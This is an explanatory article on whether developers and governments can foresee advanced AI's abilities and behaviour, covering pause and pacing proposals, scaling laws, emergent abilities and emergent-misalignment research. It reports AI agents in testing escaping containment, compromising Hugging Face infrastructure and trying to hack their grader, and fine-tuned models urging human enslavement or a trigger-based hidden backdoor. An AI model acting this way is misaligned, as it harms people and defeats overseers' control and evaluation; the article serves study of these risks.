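# How well developers and governments can foresee the effects of advanced AI, and the case for a development pause

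## The claim that no one understands advanced AI, and what a pause means

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to a defined kind of work, usually the training of models more powerful than any that exist. Supporters mostly argue that the companies building these systems cannot tell in advance what the systems will do, and that governments cannot react in time. The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute addressed the letter to all AI laboratories eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market.

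The signatories wrote that laboratories were racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a halt. Other AI research could continue. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared, independently audited safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power.

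By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. At least three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no laboratory paused.

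The request for a pause depends on both the claim that no one understands advanced AI and a rule about who has the burden of proof. Under this rule, developers should build powerful systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and the larger the possible effects, the more confidence they need. Someone who puts that burden on those who want to stop a technology can accept the claim and still reject the request.

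### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase about creators combines several claims, and people who repeat it often mean different ones. One is that developers cannot say what a model will be able to do before they build it. Another is that even when they know what a model can do, they cannot say what it will do, especially in untested situations. A third concerns the effects on society once millions of people, firms and states use the technology. The last is that governments learn of all this too late and act too slowly.

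A developer can know what a model is able to do without foreseeing what it will do, and the reverse. According to Business Standard, OpenAI was running tests in July 2026 to find the upper limit of its models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves. They gained internet access that nobody had meant them to have and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was looking for hacking skill and found it, but had not foreseen where the agents would use it. Conversely, a model could reliably refuse to help with weapons even though its developer had badly misjudged how much it knows about them.

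Even a complete understanding of a model would not be enough to predict its effects on society, which also depend on how many firms buy it, what their competitors do and how legislatures respond. But totals are sometimes easier to forecast than their parts. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

Governments could fall behind even if developers foresaw everything, because the knowledge stays inside companies or legislation takes years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasizes how slowly political institutions move, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. But a government can act sensibly without knowing much. A regulator with the power to hold back a product needs to know only that nobody has shown it to be safe.

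### Predicting is not explaining

The word "understand" is also ambiguous, because it can mean explaining how a system works or predicting what it does. On explanation, the letter's signatories have since gained support from someone well placed to dispute their claim. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" in September 2026. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports his view that developers grow AI more than they design it. Researchers can identify individual mechanisms inside a model but cannot fully explain the whole, much as neuroscientists understand parts of the brain but not how it produces intelligence. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026), Pachocki says that even the researchers who train the systems cannot fully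 describe them. This is close to what the signatories wrote in 2023.

People can sometimes predict how something will behave without understanding it. Medieval harbours kept usable tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. Meteorologists, by contrast, know the equations that govern the atmosphere but cannot forecast a particular day's rain a month ahead. In AI, scaling laws are similar to tide tables. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the amount of computation used to train it. Where these formulas work, they do so without any account of what happens inside the model.

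Control differs from both, since a farmer can fence in cattle without knowing where they would wander. Similarly, if containment is good enough, a developer can tolerate a good deal of ignorance about what a model would do outside it. The Hugging Face attack is especially troubling on this point because the agents got around the containment.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. It begins as a large collection of adjustable numbers with random values. In pre-training, the developer has it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The total calculation is called the training compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as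 one multiplication. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes the model's abilities, which is what Pachocki means by growing.

Developers can closely track a model's prediction error, often using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next word. OpenAI treats perplexity as the nearest thing to a model's IQ, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself concedes it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Forecasting the error also does not yet tell developers how well a model will do the tasks people care about, such as writing working code or finding a hole in a bank's software.

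A freshly pre-trained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The claim about behaviour applies mainly to post-training. Scores are based on results, and quite different inner habits can produce the same result, so a model with a high score may have learned to do the task or to satisfy the scorer. A high score therefore does not establish alignment, which is the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents in the Hugging Face affair also tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them.

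Staff and outside evaluators then test the finished model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. Good tests can make up for a poor forecast of abilities, since a developer who could not predict what a model would be able to do may still find out before anyone else uses it. Behaviour is harder to test. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* accepts that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but adds, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

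The claim about society becomes relevant when a company releases a model. But models now affect the world before release too, which they hardly did in the older picture. The attack on Hugging Face took place during testing, and companies now use unreleased models to help build the next ones. This loop, in which AI helps to make more capable AI, which speeds up the next round, is called recursive self-improvement. A government that first examines a model on its release date may therefore be too late. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants companies to disclose more about training and their internal use of models, because he thinks the public cannot decide democratically about things it has not heard of.

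It matters which stage a slowdown delays. Later releases may satisfy someone who worries mainly about jobs, but they do very little to address concerns about what an agent does inside the laboratory.

### Pause, moratorium, conditional pause, pacing

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, uses the term "capability restraint" for all the ways of holding back what AI can do, as opposed to making a given system safer or measuring its risks better. The basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time, and developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe.

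The 2023 letter is the standard example of a pause, with a minimum length, a threshold (GPT-4) and the expectation that work will resume. A moratorium is a halt that many actors agree on or that an authority imposes. A pause that binds every laboratory is also a moratorium. The 2023 signatories asked laboratories to agree to one and wanted governments to impose it if they did not.

A moratorium need not have an end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. EA Crux Project's page *Pause Advocacy* lists among them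 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, and again Acemoglu and Wozniak. The statement goes well beyond the 2023 request because developers would have to win over both scientists and the public, however long that took. It is also narrower, since it covers only superintelligence. It does not specify how broad the scientific consensus must be.

Under a conditional pause, a developer continues its work but commits to halt if a model reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous abilities and stop if they find them. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample is small, and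 people who agree on the principle may set very different thresholds for "sufficiently dangerous".

The main term in 2026 is "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His example is companies that take adequate time to align and safeguard each model and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Pacing may still involve temporarily stopping particular activities. Business Standard lists delaying a large training run, holding back a release and limiting access to dangerous abilities.

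### Who has asked for what in 2026

The demand for restraint came mostly from outside the companies in 2023 and 2025, but on 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

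The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which Fortune (2026) paraphrased as having the tools available if a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a count that Mowshowitz reprints, they made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though senior people were well represented. The wording also allowed people with different aims to sign. One OpenAI signatory wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping," while a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban in the near future. The statement is good evidence that many insiders fear the speed of the work, but much weaker evidence for any one remedy.

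On 12 September Amodei published an essay saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited two things already happening, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed on pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judges that neither reply fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The laboratories could still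 use those capabilities themselves. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, welcomed the essay and pointed to his own plan for a standards body that would test models before release.

The same people spoke again on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he also wants the US government to have the power to halt development of advanced systems temporarily on safety grounds, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. These positions are consistent if the first is about a general pause and the second about a conditional one with legal force. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how far superintelligence may outstrip people and require proof of sufficient safeguards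 before developers cross each capability threshold. As Diario TI observes, the main difference is who decides, since OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between laboratories and Anthropic would rely on law.

Other industry leaders want no slowdown. Reuters' round-up *Les leaders du secteur technologique, les directeurs généraux de Wall Street* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects the calls for one and holds each laboratory responsible for the safety of its own models, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia sees no need for new regulation. Amodei and Altman stop short of calling for a general halt to frontier training, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who want to stop training new models entirely.

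## Predicting a model's abilities before it is built

Developers can forecast a model's pre-training error more accurately than anything else about it. They usually measure this error as the loss. For each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. The best-known scaling law for the loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

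L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The researchers trained many models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and found that the best-fitting constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the size term takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times the data.

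The formula helps a developer decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a bigger model has to train on less data. The researchers tested their advice on this split against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did predict text better.

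Still, a scaling law is a fit to past experiments, and a bad fit can mislead a whole industry. An earlier law, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), implied that parameters should grow much faster than data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) says that developers under-trained their early language models as a result.

It is also unclear how far the formula holds beyond the data used to fit it. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the formula described the original Chinchilla experiments well when fitted to all the runs. Its predictions got worse when they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and then predicted runs with up to 50 times more. Their replacement formula also accounts for batch size, which is how much data a model processes between adjustments. It predicted better across compute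 gaps of up to 1,000-fold, but they tested it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

Forecasting is difficult partly because of the small models that forecasters start from. Lourie and colleagues found that these are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but an accurate one appeared when they tried 256. Even then, independent fits that agreed near the data gave increasingly different predictions further from it, because small sampling errors produced very different estimates of E, the error that remains however large the model gets.

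### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

GPT-4 is several generations old but remains a well-documented case of a developer forecasting its own frontier model's performance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. It fitted the law to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began and used no partial results. GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

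This is a much longer extrapolation than the one Li and Maddison struggled with. OpenAI probably had an easier problem, since it controlled the whole training recipe and needed to predict only one model. It also published only one successful prediction, which outsiders could not repeat because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

OpenAI then tried to predict GPT-4's ability to solve HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. An improvement from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 is almost invisible on an ordinary chart, but it is a large, measurable step on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted the problems into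 six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. This seriously limits its use in deciding whether to pause development, because the abilities that would justify a pause, such as planning a new kind of cyberattack, are likely to be ones that no small model has shown.

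Extrapolation failed in a different way on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of the result. For example, a man who pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 is right to take the bet, even if he loses. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees several examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then has to judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. Larger models had been doing worse at this, apparently because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that it would fail.

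### From low error to right answers

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so one can infer little from it about which skills have improved. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. They could not have predicted these differences from the formula, because N and D are the same for every subject.

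Even for a single question, a model's score depends indirectly on its error. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps from error to score on multiple-choice tests. Using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question rose with training compute.

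The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between this quantity and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step converts the logarithm back into a probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so it does not change rank correlations.

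The correlation between compute and a model's score weakened most when the tester discarded everything except the answers on offer and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. After this step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The tester then marked the model right if the correct answer had the highest probability, and wrong otherwise. The resulting accuracy followed compute even less closely.

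Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it chooses that answer instead. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

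A model can therefore improve on the quantity that scaling laws predict and still score worse on a test. For example, a small model might assign a probability of 0.04 to the right answer and 0.01 to each wrong one, and so get the question right. A larger model assigns 0.10 to the right answer, but it has also learned a common misconception and assigns 0.15 to that wrong answer, so it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities on right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, but for any given probability on the right answer, the probabilities on the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question, and leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

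Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts do not cancel out over a long test, because moving probability between two wrong answers affects the score only if one of them can overtake the right answer. However, they also cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of varied benchmarks. Averages may well be the better target for prediction, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon is asking about a particular task.

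### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which drew attention to tasks on which models below a certain size perform at about chance and larger ones suddenly do well. If abilities really appear this way, tests on small models won't reveal them in advance. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo responded in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks.

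Test scores can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, with no credit for a partly correct answer. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success is p^10. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 succeeds about 0.1% of the time, so it would most likely score zero on a hundred test questions. The success rate rises to 11% at an accuracy of 0.80, 35% at 0.90, and 90% at 0.99.

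A researcher who measures accuracy per token, or samples enough attempts to detect rare successes, can foresee the rise in performance. OpenAI's work on HumanEval relied on the same idea. The two sides are partly answering different questions, though. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a jump in ability can be foreseeable, but it can still be sudden for the people it affects. A program with one wrong token in ten may not run at all, so a model's user does go from a useless tool to a useful one over a short range of model sizes.

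Better scoring does not always make abilities predictable either. The Brier score gives partial credit according to how much probability a model puts on each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that it could not restore the lost link between performance and compute, because it still depends on the probability given to the wrong answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also cites later experiments in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" whatever the measure. The 2023 criticism therefore explains many sudden jumps, but developers cannot assume that it will explain future ones.

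### How often a simple forecast works

Lourie and colleagues measured how often performance on downstream tasks, the tasks people care about, follows a simple trend. They used results for 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several standard collections of text. For each task, they checked whether the score plotted against the loss was close to a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss such as taking its exponential. This was true for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or improved suddenly.

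The figure is approximate, because the researchers judged closeness from the shape of each plot and stated no numerical cut-off. Someone else might sort a few tasks differently. The models were also small compared with frontier models, and nobody has shown that the proportion is the same for those. A stronger finding is that the same task could change category depending on the experiment. On one test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

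Some of the irregularity thus comes from faulty measurements. Lourie and colleagues had to drop one task because the testing software contained wrong answers. They compare the field to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how, and think forecasting could improve in the same way. For now, developers have to check that a trend exists for a particular task and setting before relying on it.

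In 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues narrowed the problem by holding the training data fixed. They built on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have similar abilities, which seems to hold even when the models differ in size, design and training settings. They checked this finding on a few easy tasks with two versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and the results for both fell on a common curve.

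A developer who changes only the design of a model can therefore use the loss to compare the versions, but cannot tell from it which abilities a lower loss will bring. The comparison also stops working when the data change, and developers have good reason to change their data from one model to the next. This may be part of why perplexity, which Pachocki described as hard to compare between laboratories, is a poor common measure for an outside regulator.

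### Post-training and longer reasoning

Everything so far concerns what a model learns in pre-training. In 2023, pre-training accounted for most of a model's performance on exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training. It is no longer safe to assume that post-training makes so little difference on every kind of task.

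Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 open models, most of which other people had already post-trained in many ways. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models should score below, rather than an average score, as a measure of what good post-training can achieve. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

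The method held up well on four of six benchmarks, where the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin applies to the share of models, not to predictions of their scores. Taking compute into account helped less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in these shares was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also compared models only within the range of compute that the earlier and later periods had in common. Their results are therefore useful for predicting what the next models will do with a familiar amount of compute, but much less useful for a model with ten times the compute of any before it.

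Mathematics was an exception to this pattern. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their 2022–2026 data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on factual knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Later models of a given size may also have trained for longer on better data, so these gains cannot all be attributed to post-training. Leaked test questions could also explain some of them. The researchers found no clear evidence of leakage in frontier models' scores on a newer mathematics test, though they could not rule out a modest effect.

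Whatever the mix of causes, a forecast based on model size alone would have failed here. Rules that use size or training compute as a proxy for danger have the same weakness, because a model that is harmless with one year's post-training methods may not be harmless with the next year's. A pause on larger training runs would not affect progress in post-training.

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses at run time. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, or make several attempts and keep the best. A user can pay for more of this without changing N or D. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and many tasks have no reliable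 checker, so the gain is often smaller. But for code and mathematics, where checking is easy, a developer who knows a model's loss and its score on single attempts may still badly underestimate what a determined user can get it to do.

### Forecasts by date

The methods above predict what a model of known size or compute will be able to do. Governments more often want to know when models will gain an ability, which also depends on how much companies spend and what their researchers invent.

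Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models' test scores would rise. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, published the predictions of 73 competitive forecasters for the best score on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the average prediction was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 figure in March 2022, fifteen months early. By March 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, 23 points above the prediction for that June.

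AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) made a similar error in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. This one miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes occur, but both groups also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks. The specialists did better than the superforecasters, but not by enough for their forecasts to serve as a reliable early warning.

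Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. When the group later graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Two-thirds of such an extreme pace is still fast, and if it continued, the scenario's events would happen a year or so late. The group's forecasts were also among the most aggressive, so its error is weak evidence that forecasters in general expect too much.

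On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the crowd's expected dates for general AI moved much earlier after the model releases of 2022 and 2023, and some of them later moved back again. Nobody can check these forecasts until the dates pass. The questions define general AI by a list of tests, so a single unmet test can delay the expected date even while models improve quickly on everything else. A government that watched only this date could conclude that the danger was receding in a year when models became much better at hacking.

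## Predicting how a model will behave

Developers need to predict how a model will behave as well as measure what it can do. In post-training, they try to make its behaviour predictable by rewarding good conduct on a limited number of examples and relying on the model to generalise, or behave similarly in situations the examples don't cover. A model has to generalise to be useful, because nobody can write an example for every request. But generalisation also means that a few thousand examples on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, where the developer may not think to check.

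### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on a narrow set of flawed examples. Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation, and his colleagues reported it in February 2025. They found it by accident while studying how well language models can describe themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In one experiment, they trained a model on examples of people choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The model then described its own decisions as "bold", although the data never mentioned risk.

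Next they collected 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They used these to fine-tune several models, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. When asked, one model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The alignment score made the researchers suspicious, so they asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. But when they moved on to innocent questions, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested muffins made with antifreeze to a user who was tired of her husband.

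The journal version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. LaSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had trained it to do. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers had selected. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and appeared in GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked for answers in code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers half the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

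The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes a control model trained on the same requests with secure answers, which showed no misalignment. Another control was trained on the same insecure answers, but the researchers rewrote the requests so that users asked for flawed code for educational purposes. That model showed no misalignment either, so the insecure code alone could not have caused the change. The amount of data also mattered, since training on 500 different examples had little effect.

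The insecure-code model also behaved differently from a jailbroken model, which has been made to stop refusing harmful requests. It refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken model did, but it also gave malicious answers to harmless questions much more often. It could therefore have scored fairly well on a safety test made up of harmful requests.

In another variant, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. The model became misaligned only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen a normal model, however many questions they asked.

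Training a model to write insecure code can affect much else, including its advice about marriage, because the model uses largely the same internal numbers for all its tasks. One hypothesis is that pre-training, on text by all kinds of writers, leaves a model able to imitate many characters. Fine-tuning could then teach it only to write flawed code, or could strengthen a character who would write such code and has other bad habits. OpenAI's researchers reported evidence for the second possibility in June 2025. They found that training on either insecure code or incorrect medical advice amplified what they called a "misaligned persona". The educational control fits this explanation, since a helpful teacher might write the same code.

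### Did experts fail to predict it?

Before publishing, Betley's team described possible results to AI safety researchers who did not know the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the statements against humanity. Edward Turner and colleagues, who extended the experiment later in 2025, cite this survey as evidence of serious gaps in the understanding of alignment. They did not repeat the survey, so their paper does not independently confirm its findings.

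Some readers found the result obvious once they had seen it. One reader quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary that collects the early reactions, thought that deliberately training a model against its users' interests would naturally make it worse in general. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, replied that the survey had found otherwise. This is a good reply, because the survey's respondents answered without hindsight. However, they called the result surprising rather than making a forecast that proved wrong. The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists did not expect this behaviour, but weaker evidence that they could not have predicted it if asked to think carefully about this particular training run.

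### How much of the effect is measurement?

Since 2025 researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but they have also found serious problems in how they measure it. In most experiments another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took a fixed set of answers and changed only the scoring. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the cut-off counted.

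*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a possible reason why the cut-off matters so much. The judge in its experiments used only about ten different scores. If a judge gives many answers exactly 30, including or excluding that score can change the result considerably. Rates from two papers can therefore be compared safely only if the researchers used the same judge, questions and rules.

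Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data that was strange but harmless. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% were scored as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. These rates are close to the 6% that Betley's team found on their larger question set, but the two studies used different models and scoring, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that some of the misalignment researchers attribute to malicious data comes from unusual fine-tuning of any kind, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

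This weakens the idea that the model has learned a lesson about malice, but it does little to help developers predict behaviour. They might think to screen training data for insecure code, but few would think to check it for bad taste in music.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a superficial feature of the training data, the length of the answers, could mislead researchers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse this, and more training on risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The result is mainly evidence against the claim that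 a little good data reliably reverses emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues do not deny that the phenomenon exists.

### Eight behaviours instead of one score

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items that measure eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has not generalised if it only gives more bad medical advice.

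For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

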